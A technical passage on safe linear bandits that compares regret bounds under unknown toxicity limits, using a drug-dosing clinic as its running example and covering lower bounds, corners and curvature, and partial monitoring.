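| Response must lie in | Any closed, bounded set $E$ with an interior | Convex set with a ball around zero |
| Available actions | Any closed, bounded set | Star-shaped about zero |
| Exploration phase | $T'$ random rounds | None |
| Regret, convex region | $T^{2/3}$ | $\sqrt T$ |

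The set $E$ contains a ball around zero whenever the starting set, which holds the actions that are safe for every matrix within the known bounds, has a nonempty interior. Hutchinson and colleagues already assume this in the sharpness paper. The starting set then contains some nonzero action $x$. As the rows of $\Theta$ range over all vectors of length at most $S$, the response $\Theta x$ takes every value in a cube of half-width $S\|x\|$ around zero. All these responses lie in $E$ because $x$ is safe for every such matrix, so $E$ contains the cube and therefore a ball.

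The two papers still make different assumptions about the reward. The scaling proof extends in a few lines to any reward function $f$ with the constant $M$, although neither paper contains this argument. Let $E$ be convex and let the action set be star-shaped about zero. Let $r$ now be the half-width of a cube around zero inside $E$, and let $D$ be the largest distance from zero to a point of $E$.

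In each round, the learner chooses an action $\tilde x_t$ and a matrix $\tilde\Theta_t$ from the confidence set that together maximize $f(\tilde\Theta_t\tilde x_t)$, on the condition that this response lies in $E$. The best action and the true matrix satisfy the condition, so the maximum is at least the best safe reward. The learner then scales $\tilde x_t$ down until it is certainly safe. The previous proof works with a cube in place of the ball, which removes the factor $\sqrt n$. The scaling factor is at least $r/(r+w_t(\tilde x_t))$, and so

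$$1-\alpha_t\ \le\ \frac{w_t(x_t)}{r} .$$

The response to the played action differs from the promised response $\tilde\Theta_t\tilde x_t$ for two reasons. Scaling moves the promised response by at most $(1-\alpha_t)D$. The error in $\tilde\Theta_t$ changes the response to $x_t$ by at most $\sqrt n\,w_t(x_t)$. Multiplying the total by $M$ bounds the regret of the round, and the elliptical potential lemma then gives

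$$R_T\ \le\ M\Big(\frac Dr+\sqrt n\Big)\,2\beta_T\sqrt{2dT\log\!\Big(1+\frac{T}{\lambda d}\Big)} .$$

For convex limits and star-shaped action sets, the $T^{2/3}$ rate in the sharpness paper therefore comes from the explore-then-exploit algorithm, not the region. The scaling version also does not require the learner to set $T'$ or know the maximum shrinkage. Like the original algorithm, it assumes the learner can solve a potentially hard maximization problem exactly.

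The improvement matters at realistic sample sizes. In the earlier trial with two drugs, a million patients and a square of accepted responses, the explore-then-exploit theorem applied only after $T' \approx 126{,}000$ random rounds. Its bound is then about $1{,}400{,}000M$, no better than assuming the worst safe response for every patient. The scaling bound is about $230{,}000M$.

The proof uses the convexity of $E$ only to ensure that $E$ contains the segments between its points and points of the cube, so it also covers a five-pointed star centred on the zero response. It doesn't cover regions with cusps, and it leaves open whether another algorithm could improve on $T^{4/5}$ for them. The proof also fails if the action set doesn't contain the segment from each action to zero, and gaps in the action set can make the problem much harder.

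There has been a similar improvement in online convex optimization, where the learner chooses a point in each round and then faces a new convex loss function, which need not follow any pattern. *Optimistic Safety for Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Constraints* (Hutchinson, Chen and Alizadeh, 2025) proves √T regret, up to logarithmic factors, with no constraint violation. For fixed linear constraints, the best earlier bound under the same assumptions was $T^{2/3}$. The new result also covers linear constraints that vary randomly between rounds.

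### A safe action other than zero

A clinic may know that its current treatment is safe but not have the option of giving no treatment. The learner can then scale proposals towards the current treatment, but the confidence widths no longer shrink in exact proportion, because some uncertainty about that treatment remains.

*Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade and Saligrama, 2025) solves this problem for convex action sets with several unknown linear limits. The learner first repeats the safe action until it has a good estimate of that action's slack, $\Gamma$. This takes about $1/\Gamma^2$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors. Later it returns to the safe action whenever the uncertainty about that action is too large compared with the slack. In all other rounds it proposes an action and scales it towards the safe one.

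They also make the proposals easier to compute. They describe ROFUL's search through the optimistic set as computationally infeasible in general. Their method instead adds random noise to the estimated parameters and solves the resulting problem as if the estimates were exact, an approach called Thompson sampling. This problem has only linear constraints, apart from those that define the action set. A single random vector shifts the reward estimate in one direction and all the constraint estimates in the opposite direction, because with independent shifts each additional constraint would have its own chance of excluding good proposals. The regret bound is of order $\sqrt{d^3T}$, which is larger than ROFUL's by a factor of $\sqrt d$.

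### How thickness enters the constant

All these bounds grow as the region becomes thinner around the safe point. ROFUL's bound has the factor $1/b$, and the bounds for convex sets have $1/r$. In Gangrade and Saligrama's bound the factor is

$$1+\frac{\text{reward gap of the safe action}}{\text{slack of the safe action}} ,$$

where the reward gap is the difference in reward between the best action and the safe one. They describe this factor as the price of always being safe. Under a weaker requirement, where the learner may break the limits as long as the total violation grows more slowly than $T$, another version of their algorithm keeps both regret and violation at order $\sqrt{d^3T}$ without this factor.

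The same ratio also applies to ROFUL, although Theorem 1 has a larger constant. A slightly different proof avoids the known bound $S_a$. Since optimistic rewards scale with the action, the optimistic reward of $x_t$ is at least $\alpha_t\,\theta\cdot x_*$. Its true reward is at most $w_t(x_t)$ lower. With the bound on $1-\alpha_t$, this gives

$$\theta\cdot(x_*-x_t)\ \le\ (1-\alpha_t)\,\theta\cdot x_*+w_t(x_t)\ \le\ \Big(1+\frac{\theta\cdot x_*}{b}\Big)w_t(x_t) .$$

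The zero action has reward 0 and slack $b$, so the factor is Gangrade and Saligrama's ratio with zero as the safe action. In the one-drug clinic with a benefit of 1 per unit of dose, this factor is 2, while the factor in Theorem 1 is 6. The published bounds for ROFUL and the method with the enlarged confidence set do not show which method is better in general. With the smaller factor, ROFUL's bound is never worse than the other method's, because the other method's factor is $1+S_\theta/b$.

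By this ratio, a low limit alone does not make a problem hard. If the clinic lowers its toxicity limit from 0.5 to 0.05, the best dose falls from 0.5 to 0.05 and its benefit falls in proportion, so the factor stays at 2. Regret is high when the best action earns much more than the safe one and the safe action has little slack, because the learner must then know the toxicity of a valuable action very precisely before playing it at full strength.

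For the three stretched diamonds, $D/r$ is 3, 5 and 7, the same factors by which the tips recede when a cube shrinks the diamonds. Sharpness therefore still affects regret on convex regions, but through the constant in front of $\sqrt T$. Adding $\sqrt n$, which is about 1.7 here, gives a total factor that rises only from 4.7 for the shortest diamond to 8.7 for the longest.

### Why thin regions must cost more

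A simple calculation for the one-drug clinic shows that no algorithm can remove the dependence on thickness. Let doses range from 0 to 1, let the benefit equal the dose, and let the noise be normal with standard deviation $\rho$. Suppose the true toxicity slope is exactly $b$, so that the full dose is safe and is the best one.

Now consider a second possible slope, $b+\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon=\rho/\sqrt T$, for which the highest safe dose is only $b/(b+\varepsilon)$. The toxicity readings from $T$ patients are not enough to tell the two slopes apart reliably. More precisely, the probability of any event that depends on those readings differs by at most $1/2$ between the two cases. Under the second slope, a safe learner must keep every dose at or below $b/(b+\varepsilon)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Under the first slope, it therefore does the same with probability at least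 $1/2-\delta$, although the full dose would have been safe. Its regret is then at least

$$T\cdot\frac{\varepsilon}{b+\varepsilon}=\frac{\rho\sqrt T}{b+\rho/\sqrt T} .$$

With a million patients and noise of scale 0.6, this is about 1,200 for $b=0.5$ and about 6,000 for $b=0.1$.

Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, use a similar argument for Markov decision processes, the standard model for learning sequences of actions. In each episode, their learner chooses a policy, which fixes the probability of every action in every state. The policy's expected costs must stay within given limits in every episode. The learner knows one safe policy with slack $s_0$, but some other policy may have more. Let $s_*$ be the largest slack that any policy has. For slacks of at most $1/8$ and a long enough run, they prove that regret must be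 of order at least

$$\frac{\sqrt T}{s_*}+\frac{1}{s_0 s_*} .$$

The examples in the proof have one cost limit, three actions and one step per episode. A policy is then a point in a triangle, and its expected cost is linear in the action probabilities, so the safe policies form a convex region.

Here the learner moves towards a safe point by playing the safe policy with some probability and the proposed policy otherwise. It sets the probability so that the expected costs are certain to stay within the limits. The original analysis of this method gave regret of order $\sqrt T/s_0^2$ for slacks below 1. Zuo and Stradi improve this to $\sqrt T/s_0$ by weighting the uncertainty about the proposed policy by the probability that the learner plays it. The step from $w_t(\tilde x_t)$ to $w_t(x_t)$ plays the same role in ROFUL.

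If the learner first searches for a safe policy with more slack, $s_*$ replaces $s_0$ in the main term. Using optimistic estimates of the costs, the learner picks the policy that seems to have the most slack, then computes how much slack it can guarantee for that policy. It mixes this policy with the known safe one while it collects data, and stops searching once it has a policy whose guaranteed slack is at least half the optimistic estimate. Up to logarithms, the search takes about $1/(s_0s_*)$ episodes, and the total regret matches the lower bound in its dependence on $T$, $s_0$ and $s_*$. The constant in front of $\sqrt T$ therefore depends on the thickest part of the region and not on where the learner starts.

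No safe learner can avoid the regret from the search. In the second part of the lower bound, two actions have low losses, but the learner doesn't know which of them has the low cost. A policy that is safe in both cases can give these actions a total probability of only about $s_0/s_*$. Each play of either action gives information of order $s_*^2$ about which case holds, so the learner gains about $s_0s_*$ per episode and needs about $1/(s_0s_*)$ episodes to tell the cases apart. If $s_0=0.01$ and $s_*=0.1$, that is about 1,000 episodes, ignoring constants. Over a million episodes, the main term of the regret is then 10,000, compared with 100,000 for a learner that keeps its original safe policy.

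## Corners and curvature in known and unknown regions

Under an unknown convex limit, ROFUL has the same $\sqrt T$ regret rate on polytopes and on curved regions. When the learner knows the region, regret can grow as slowly as $\log^2 T$ on a polytope, but every learner has regret of about $d\sqrt T$ on a ball.

### Why corners help when the region is known

Suppose the clinic knows exactly which dose pairs are safe and only has to learn the benefit vector $\theta$. In each round it gives the dose pair $x$ with the highest optimistic reward, $\hat\theta_t\cdot x+\beta_t\|x\|_{V_t^{-1}}$. This reward is convex in $x$, so it reaches its maximum over a polytope at a corner. The clinic therefore chooses among only finitely many dose pairs.

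Let $g$ be the difference in reward between the best corner and the next best one. A round then costs either nothing or at least $g$. Optimism also keeps the regret $r_t$ of a round below the confidence width $w_t(x_t)$, so $r_t\le r_t^2/g\le w_t(x_t)^2/g$. The determinant argument behind the elliptical potential lemma bounds the sum of the squared widths directly, without the extra factor of $\sqrt T$:

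$$R_T\ \le\ \frac1g\sum_{t=1}^T w_t(x_t)^2\ \le\ \frac{8d\beta_T^2}{g}\log\!\Big(1+\frac{T}{\lambda d}\Big).$$

Since $\beta_T^2$ grows like $d\log T$, the regret is of order $d^2\log^2T/g$. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proved a bound of this kind in their 2011 conference paper.

*Gray-Box Optimization using Optimism in the Face of Uncertainty* (Baumgärtner, Simpson and Diehl, 2026) extends the argument to costs that are a known function of a model's output, where only the model's parameters are unknown. Its regret bound over $N$ rounds is of order $\sqrt N\log N$ in general and $\log^2N$ for finite action sets with a gap. The $\log^2N$ rate also holds on a polytope if the cost is concave in the action for every possible parameter, because the learner can then always pick a corner.

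In the earlier trial with two drugs and a million patients, the corner bound is about $6{,}500/g$, and the general bound of order $d\sqrt T$ is about 80,000. The corner bound is smaller when $g$ exceeds 0.08. With a billion patients, the corner bound roughly doubles, while the general bound grows about 44-fold.

A polytope with many corners loses this advantage. If $\theta$ has length 1 and points at a corner of a regular 36-sided polygon inscribed in the unit disk, the next corner is only 0.015 worse. For a million patients, this makes the corner bound about 425,000, well above the general bound.

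### Why a ball costs more

Because a ball has no corners, any error in the estimated direction of $\theta$ changes which action looks best, whereas on a polytope a small error usually leaves the best corner unchanged.

On the unit ball, the best action has length 1 and points along $\theta$. An action on the surface with a small component $s$ perpendicular to $\theta$ incurs regret of about $\|\theta\|s^2/2$. The information it provides about $\theta$ in that perpendicular direction is also proportional to $s^2$, so the regret per unit of information is roughly constant for small $s$.

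Suppose the values of $s^2$ in one perpendicular direction add up to $n$. The learner then knows that component of $\theta$ to within about $\rho/\sqrt n$, so it aims wrong by about $\rho/(\|\theta\|\sqrt n)$ and loses about $\rho^2/(2\|\theta\|n)$ per round. Over $T$ rounds the cost for this direction is

$$\frac{\|\theta\|\,n}{2}+\frac{T\rho^2}{2\|\theta\|\,n},$$

which is smallest at $n=\rho\sqrt T/\|\theta\|$, where it equals $\rho\sqrt T$. A ball has $d-1$ perpendicular directions, so the total is about $(d-1)\rho\sqrt T$. In one dimension the ball is an interval, which has two corners, and this cost disappears.

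Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis proved in *Linearly Parameterized Bandits* (2010) that regret on the unit sphere is of order $d\sqrt T$. Dani, Hayes and Kakade had already proved a lower bound of this order for another curved action set in *Stochastic Linear Optimization under Bandit Feedback* (2008).

### Two limits that the data cannot tell apart

Gangrade, Chen and Saligrama (2024), in *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes*, ask whether the logarithmic rate survives when the learner doesn't know some of the faces. Their learner receives noisy readings of the reward and of each unknown constraint. It doesn't have to satisfy per-round safety, and it knows no safe action at the start. They measure regret and violation separately:

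$$\mathcal E_T=\sum_{t=1}^T\big(\theta\cdot(x_*-x_t)\big)_+,\qquad \mathcal S_T=\sum_{t=1}^T\Big(\max_i\,(a_i\cdot x_t-b_i)\Big)_+ .$$

The subscript $+$ replaces negative values with zero, so an overly cautious round cannot make up for an unsafe one.

Gangrade and colleagues call a problem well separated if every corner other than the best one either earns at least a fixed amount less than the best corner or breaks a limit by at least that amount. This covers the corners of the feasible region and those of the larger polytope that the known limits define. If the learner were given a list of all these corners, both regret and violation would be of order $\log^2T$. They prove that without this list, every algorithm has some well-separated problem on which the expected value of $\mathcal E_T$ or of $\mathcal S_T$ is at least $\sqrt T/64$, for $T\ge16$.

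Like the earlier lower bound for thin regions, the proof compares two possible toxicity slopes for one drug. Doses range from 0 to 1, benefit equals the dose, and the toxicity limit is $1/4$. The toxicity slope is either $(1+\kappa)/2$ or $(1-\kappa)/2$ for some small $\kappa$, and the noise is normal with standard deviation 1. The highest safe doses for the two slopes are

$$x^+=\frac{1}{2(1+\kappa)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad x^-=\frac{1}{2(1-\kappa)} .$$

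For $\kappa\le1/4$, both problems are well separated because a dose of 0 loses at least 0.4 and a dose of 1 exceeds the limit by at least $1/8$. Setting $\kappa=1/\sqrt T$ gives slopes of 0.505 and 0.495 when $T=10{,}000$, and the best doses are about 0.495 and 0.505, respectively.

Any dose the learner picks is wrong for one of the two slopes. Let $\bar x$ be the midpoint between the two best doses. A dose of $\bar x$ or more breaks the limit by at least $\kappa/4$ if the slope is the high one, and a dose below $\bar x$ loses at least $\kappa/2$ of benefit if the slope is the low one.

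The learner cannot reliably tell from the readings which slope is true. The benefit readings have the same distribution in both cases, so only the toxicity readings can help. At any dose $x$, the average toxicity differs by $\kappa x\le\kappa$ between the two cases. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how well data can distinguish two distributions, is therefore at most $\kappa^2/2$ per reading and $T\kappa^2/2=1/2$ over all $T$ readings.

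Let $A$ be the event that at least half the doses are $\bar x$ or more. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, a standard bound on the errors of any test between two distributions, gives

$$P^+(A)+P^-(\text{not }A)\ \ge\ \tfrac12e^{-1/2}\approx0.30 ,$$

where $P^+$ and $P^-$ are the probabilities under the high and the low slope. One of the two terms is therefore at least 0.15. If it is $P^+(A)$, violations under the high slope add up to at least $\kappa T/8$ with that probability. If it is $P^-(\text{not }A)$, regret under the low slope does. Since $\kappa T=\sqrt T$, the expected cost is at least about $\sqrt T/53$, which is more than $\sqrt T/64$.

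For a million patients, this lower bound on regret is only about 19, but it rules out any upper bound of order $\log^2T$ that holds for all well-separated problems. The usual √T lower bounds for bandits rely on competing actions whose rewards differ by about $1/\sqrt T$. Here the rewards of the competing corners differ by constants, and the regret comes from not knowing exactly where the best corner is. The same example works in any number of dimensions, for instance as a very thin box with one unknown limit.

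A related problem arises when the learner only has to identify the best safe choice. *Safely Optimal* (2026) reports that exact identification is statistically unstable when the linear constraints are unknown, and gives lower bounds for finding a safe policy within $\epsilon$ of the best.

### Finding the binding limits without finding the corner

The lower bound allows a learner to keep regret or violation small, but not both. A learner with per-round safety has no violation, so its regret must be of order $\sqrt T$. Gangrade and colleagues' algorithm, DOSS, instead keeps regret small. It plays the action with the highest optimistic reward in the optimistic set, without scaling it down. Its regret is of order $d^2\log^2T$ divided by a gap, and its violation is of order $d\sqrt T$, up to logarithms.

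The proof describes a corner by the limits that meet there, since in $d$ dimensions a corner is the solution of $d$ independent linear equations. Each action of DOSS solves such a set of equations with plausible values in place of the unknown coefficients. DOSS can choose an action based on the wrong set of limits only while its confidence width is above a fixed threshold. The number of rounds in which this happens is at most about $d^2\log^2T$ divided by the square of the threshold. In all other rounds DOSS has found the right limits, although its estimate of where they meet is still inexact.

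For example, suppose the benefit is $x_1+2x_2$, the unknown limit is $x_2\le1/2$, and the known limits are $x_1\ge x_2$, $x_1\le1$ and $x_2\ge0$. The best corner is $(1,0.5)$. A learner with an optimistic estimate of the unknown limit might play $(1,0.55)$. This earns more than the best safe action, so the learner has no regret in that round, but it exceeds the limit by 0.05. The proof that this happens in general needs a mild condition that excludes redundant limits at the best corner.

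In 30 simulated runs of this example with 10,000 rounds each, the average regret of DOSS was close to zero. Safe-LTS, the $\sqrt T$ algorithm by Moradipari and colleagues, never broke the limit but had an average regret of more than 7,000 out of a possible 20,000. Here $\sqrt T$ is only 100, so the difference comes mostly from how slowly Safe-LTS expands its pessimistic set in this example and is weak evidence about how regret grows with $T$.

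Whether a clinic could accept DOSS's violations depends on how harmful small ones are. Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022) argue in *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits*, an earlier version of the work, that small violations are often tolerable because a patient's health responds gradually to the dose and the limit applies only to an average. If the clinic counts only rounds that exceed the limit by more than $\epsilon$, DOSS's total violation falls to order $d^2\log^2T/\epsilon$, and DOSS does not need $\epsilon$ as an input.

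On this region, which has flat faces, the rate also depends on the curvature of the penalty for violations. If the clinic scores a violation of size $v$ as $v^h$, the total is of order $T^{1-h/2}$ for $h$ below 2, up to logarithms and factors of $d$. For $h=2$, it is of order $d^2\log^2T$.

### A quick direction and a slow distance

ROFUL keeps per-round safety, so it cannot avoid the √T cost of locating the boundary. But it can sometimes avoid paying that cost in every dimension. Hutchinson and colleagues treat each action as a direction together with a distance from zero. They define a gap over directions:

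$$g_{\mathrm{dir}}=\inf\{\theta\cdot(x_*-x):\ x\text{ is feasible and not a positive multiple of }x_*\}.$$

If ROFUL picks a wrong direction, it loses at least $g_{\mathrm{dir}}$ in that round. The loss is also at most $(2S/b)\,w_t(x_t)$, by the scaling argument, so the width must be at least $b\,g_{\mathrm{dir}}/(2S)$. The bound on squared widths then limits the number of wrong directions to

$$\bar B=\frac{32\,S^2\beta_T^2\,d}{b^2g_{\mathrm{dir}}^2}\log\!\Big(1+\frac{T}{\lambda d}\Big).$$

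A learner that knows $g_{\mathrm{dir}}$ can use this to identify the best direction. It runs ROFUL until it has played some direction more than $\bar B$ times. With high probability this direction is the right one, and the learner finds it within $2\bar B+1$ rounds. It then restarts ROFUL along that direction alone, where it has only one number left to choose. The total regret is of order

$$\frac{d^2}{b^2g_{\mathrm{dir}}}+\frac{\sqrt T}{b},$$

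up to logarithms. For large $T$ this removes the factor $d$ from the general bound $d\sqrt T/b$. The remaining $\sqrt T$ comes from the one-drug problem, in which the learner already knows the direction and has to find the distance.

The guarantee is informative only when there are very many patients. For two drugs, $b=0.5$, a million patients and a large gap of 0.5, $\bar B$ is about 1.7 million, so the bound doesn't rule out ROFUL picking a wrong direction every time.

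The gap $g_{\mathrm{dir}}$ is zero whenever feasible actions in other directions lie arbitrarily close to $x_*$, because their rewards approach the best reward. In two or more dimensions, every convex region with an interior has such actions. In the example with the best corner at $(1,0.5)$, the dose pair $(1,0.499)$ is safe, lies in a different direction and has a reward only 0.002 below the best. The gap is zero in this example even though the region's corners are well separated.

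A positive gap is natural when the action set consists of finitely many rays. For example, a clinic might stock ten ready-made drug mixtures and choose only the mixture and the dose. Hutchinson and colleagues have another algorithm for this case, Safe-PE, which does not need a positive gap. It works in phases that double in length. In each phase it plays the actions with the largest confidence widths, then drops directions with low estimated rewards and extends the remaining ones as far as it can certify is safe.

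One estimate per ray is enough, because the error along a ray is proportional to the dose. Safe-PE's regret therefore depends on the number of rays only through logarithms, and it is of order $\sqrt{dT}/b^2$ when the noise is independent across rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this is lower than ROFUL's $d\sqrt T/b$ when $d$ exceeds about $1/b^2$, which is 4 for $b=0.5$ and 100 for $b=0.1$. In a simulation with ten coordinate directions, ROFUL still had lower regret than Safe-PE.

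### What tightening costs at smooth points and at corners

For a linear reward, one can calculate exactly how much a safety margin lowers the best achievable reward. The calculation is simplest when the response equals the action, so that the learner shrinks the feasible region itself by a Euclidean ball of radius $\Delta$.

If we start at any point $y$ of the shrunk region and move a distance $\Delta$ in the direction of $\theta$, we end inside the original region and the reward increases by $\|\theta\|\Delta$. The reward at $y$ is therefore at least $\|\theta\|\Delta$ lower than the reward at $x_*$. This lower bound on the loss holds for a region of any shape.

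At a smooth boundary point the loss is exactly $\|\theta\|\Delta$. Suppose a ball of radius $R_0$ fits inside the region and touches the boundary at $x_*$. Moving from $x_*$ towards the centre of that ball by $\Delta\le R_0$ gives a point around which a ball of radius $\Delta$ still fits. Since $\theta$ points straight out of the region at $x_*$, the loss from this move is $\|\theta\|\Delta$. This doesn't depend on the boundary's curvature, so the loss is the same for a disk of radius 1, a disk of radius 10 and a flat face.

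At a corner several limits $a_j\cdot x\le b_j$ hold with equality. Let each $a_j$ have length 1. Because $x_*$ is the best action, $\theta$ is a combination of the $a_j$ with nonnegative weights, $\theta=\sum_j\mu_ja_j$. The weights are the multipliers, and $\mu_j$ is the extra reward per unit by which someone loosens limit $j$. Tightening all of them by a small $\Delta$ costs

$$\Delta\sum_j\mu_j ,$$

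as long as the same limits still determine the best action. By the triangle inequality this is at least $\|\theta\|\Delta$, so a corner never costs less than a smooth point.

The extra reward lost at a corner depends on the direction of $\theta$. When $\theta$ points along the bisector of a wedge of angle $\varphi$, the multipliers sum to $\|\theta\|/\sin(\varphi/2)$, so the loss is $\|\theta\|\Delta/\sin(\varphi/2)$, which is $\|\theta\|$ times the distance the tip recedes. When $\theta$ is perpendicular to one side of the wedge, only that side has a nonzero multiplier, and the loss falls to $\|\theta\|\Delta$ even though the tip recedes just as far.

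The learner needs no margin for a known limit, so a corner can cause less regret when one of its limits is known. In the example with benefit $x_1+2x_2$, the unknown limit has multiplier 2 and the known limit $x_1\le1$ has multiplier 1. Tightening both limits by $\Delta$ reduces the benefit by $3\Delta$, while tightening only the unknown limit reduces it by $2\Delta$. The second loss is slightly less than the $2.24\Delta$ lost at a smooth boundary with the same $\theta$ when the learner shrinks the whole region.

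Curvature matters for margins larger than the radius of the curve. The table gives the loss for $\|\theta\|=1$ when the tip of a 20-degree corner is rounded off with an arc of radius 0.01.

| Boundary at the best action | $\Delta=0.1$ | $\Delta=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|
| Flat face | 0.10 | 0.0010 |
| Disk of radius 1 | 0.10 | 0.0010 |
| Corner of 20 degrees, $\theta$ along its axis | 0.58 | 0.0058 |
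| Same corner, rounded with radius 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.0010 |

A learner with a large margin loses almost as much reward at the rounded tip as at the sharp one. When the margin is below 0.01, it loses no more at the rounded tip than at a flat face. At the tip of a cusp, the loss is no longer proportional to $\Delta$, and no finite multipliers exist for a reward that increases towards the tip.

Instead of shrinking the region by a ball, a learner may tighten a smooth nonlinear constraint $q(x)\le b$ to $q(x)\le b-\Delta$. If the optimum is well behaved, the loss is $\mu\Delta$, where $\mu$ is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, plus a term of order $\Delta^2$ that can depend on curvature. If $\Delta$ is of order $1/\sqrt t$ in round $t$, the first-order terms add up to order $\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds, and the second-order terms only to order $\log T$.

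### Whether curvature can change the exponent

No published result appears to show that the regret exponent differs between curved and flat unknown boundaries. For learners that must stay safe in every round, with linear rewards and linked convex constraints, a short extension of the earlier lower bound for thin regions explains why.

The learner must choose actions $x$ that keep the response $Ax$ in a known set $G$, where the matrix $A$ is unknown. Suppose that this constraint alone determines the best action, so the boundary of the action set doesn't affect it. Let $r_*$ be the best safe reward, assumed positive, and let $D$ be the length of the longest response over all available actions. Compare $A$ with a slightly larger matrix, $(1+\varepsilon)A$, which the learner's prior bounds also allow.

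If an action $x$ is safe under the larger matrix, then $(1+\varepsilon)x$ is safe under $A$, so its reward is at most $r_*$. The reward of $x$ is therefore at most $r_*/(1+\varepsilon)$.

Take normal noise with standard deviation $\rho$ in each component and set $\varepsilon=\rho/(D\sqrt t)$. As with the two slopes in the earlier bound, the readings before round $t$ cannot reliably tell the two matrices apart. So even when $A$ is the true matrix, the learner loses at least $r_*\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ in round $t$ with probability at least $1/2-\delta$. Adding up the rounds gives, for large $T$, an expected shortfall of at least about

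$$(1-2\delta)\,\frac{\rho\,r_*}{D}\sqrt T ,$$

where rounds that earn more than $r_*$ count as zero.

The argument does not depend on the shape of $G$, so it gives a lower bound of order $\sqrt T$ whether $G$ is a disk, a square or a region with a cusp. The bound holds for each problem of this kind, not only for a worst case that depends on $T$. For the one-drug clinic with a slope of 1, a limit of 0.5 and doses up to 1, the bound is about 270 units of benefit over a million patients.

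ROFUL's upper bound on regret is also of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, for every convex $G$ that contains a ball around zero. The exponent of $T$ is therefore $1/2$ for such sets, whether the boundary is flat, curved or has many corners.

If toxicity is an unknown nonlinear function of the dose, the learner doesn't know how the boundary curves and may have to estimate it separately in many places. ROFUL's proof does not cover this case because it relies on a linear model.

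## What the played action reveals about the boundary

ROFUL's √T bound depends on feedback as well as on convexity. In every round, the learner observes a noisy constraint value for the action it just played, so playing cautiously always gives it more data about the constraint that limited its choice. Without this information in the feedback, $T^{2/3}$ regret can be unavoidable, even if the feasible region is a rectangle.

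### When the best action hides its own toxicity

In the 2019 model that Amani and colleagues built for Safe-LUCB, the learner plays an action $x$ and sees only its noisy benefit, whose average is $\theta\cdot x$. The toxicity is $\theta\cdot Bx$ for a known matrix $B$, so it equals the average benefit of a different action, $Bx$. Playing $x$ many times gives a precise estimate of $\theta\cdot x$ but can leave $\theta\cdot Bx$ uncertain unless $Bx$ is a multiple of $x$.

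Suppose a clinic measures the doses of two drugs as changes from the current treatment, each between $-1$ and 1. Let $Bx=(0,x_1)$, so the toxicity is $\theta_2x_1$, and let the toxicity limit be $1/4$. The first drug's toxicity per unit then equals the second drug's benefit per unit, which is an artificial coincidence but one the model allows.

If $\theta=(0.5,0.5)$, the feasible region is the rectangle with $x_1\le0.5$, and the best dose pair is $(0.5,1)$, which lies on the limit and has an average benefit of 0.75. Under the vector $(0.3,0.6)$, this dose pair would have the same benefit but a toxicity of 0.3, which is too high. The clinic therefore cannot tell the two vectors apart by giving $(0.5,1)$, however many times it does so. Giving the second drug alone would distinguish them, because its benefit is 0.5 under the first vector and 0.6 under the second, but each patient treated this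 way loses 0.25 of benefit.

Amani and colleagues left open whether any algorithm could improve on $T^{2/3}$ regret when the gap is zero. Moradipari and colleagues note that their $\sqrt T$ proof covers only special cases of this model. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) reports that a modified version of its algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt T\log T$ in the same model. The proof below for the two-drug example shows that no algorithm can achieve that rate for every matrix $B$ when the gap is zero. No later paper appears to have settled which matrices allow that rate.

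### Games in which information has a price

Researchers have studied the trade-off between gaining information and limiting regret for longer in partial monitoring than in safe bandits. In partial monitoring, the learner's observation may not reveal the loss of its chosen action. Piccolboni and Schindelhauer introduced the finite version in 2001. According to *An Adaptive Algorithm for Finite Stochastic Partial Monitoring* (2012), Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved in 2006 that regret of order $T^{2/3}$ is achievable whenever sublinear regret is possible, and found a game in which no learner can improve on that order.

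For example, suppose a clinic chooses between two treatments for each of $T$ patients but learns a patient's outcome only if it orders a follow-up, which reduces the total benefit by one unit. After $n$ follow-ups, it cannot reliably detect a difference of about $1/\sqrt n$ between the treatments, so it may lose that much on each remaining patient. The total loss is of order $n+T/\sqrt n$, which is smallest when $n$ is of order $T^{2/3}$. Explore-then-exploit makes the same trade-off, but the learner there could have used data from its later actions, whereas the clinic gets no data from patients without a follow-up.

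*Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (2011) sorted games with two outcomes into four classes. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) completed the classification for finite games in which an adversary picks the outcomes.

| Class | What the observations allow | Best possible regret |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | One action is always best, so the learner needs no data | 0 |
| Easy | The learner can compare two actions using only actions that are at least as good | $\sqrt T$ |
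| Hard | The learner can compare all actions, but some comparisons require worse ones | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Hopeless | The learner cannot make some of the comparisons | $T$ |

*On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) describes the hard games as those in which a learner must play an action "with a heavy price" to gain information. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) proves that the rates carry over, up to logarithmic factors, to problems with linear structure and finitely many actions. It calls a full classification for continuous actions an open question. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (2025) gives matching lower bounds for losses that need not be random.

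The 2019 safety model resembles a hard game in partial monitoring, but the classification theorems for partial monitoring do not cover it. In partial monitoring the learner may play any action, while in the 2019 model it must certify that an action is safe before playing it. Only this requirement makes the problem difficult, since without it the model is an ordinary linear bandit, in which √T regret is possible.

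### A rectangle with $T^{2/3}$ regret

A direct proof is possible for the two-drug example, using the same method as the earlier lower bounds for thin regions. This proof does not come from the papers above.

Let the noise be normal with standard deviation $\rho$, and compare

$$\theta=\big(\tfrac12,\ \tfrac12\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\theta'=\big(\tfrac12-2\varepsilon,\ \tfrac12+\varepsilon\big) .$$

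Both vectors give the same benefit at the best dose pair $(0.5,1)$. Let $u=0.5-x_1$ and $v=1-x_2$ measure how far a dose pair falls short of this pair. The learner can ignore actions with $u<0$, since they break the limit under both vectors. Under $\theta$, the regret of a round is $r=(u+v)/2$.

The average benefit readings under the two vectors differ by $\varepsilon|2u-v|$, which is at most $4\varepsilon r$, where $r$ is the round's regret. A round without regret therefore gives no information about which vector is true. Since $|2u-v|$ is also at most 3, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of one reading is at most $6\varepsilon^2r/\rho^2$. Over the run, the divergence is at most $6\varepsilon^2/\rho^2$ times the expected regret.

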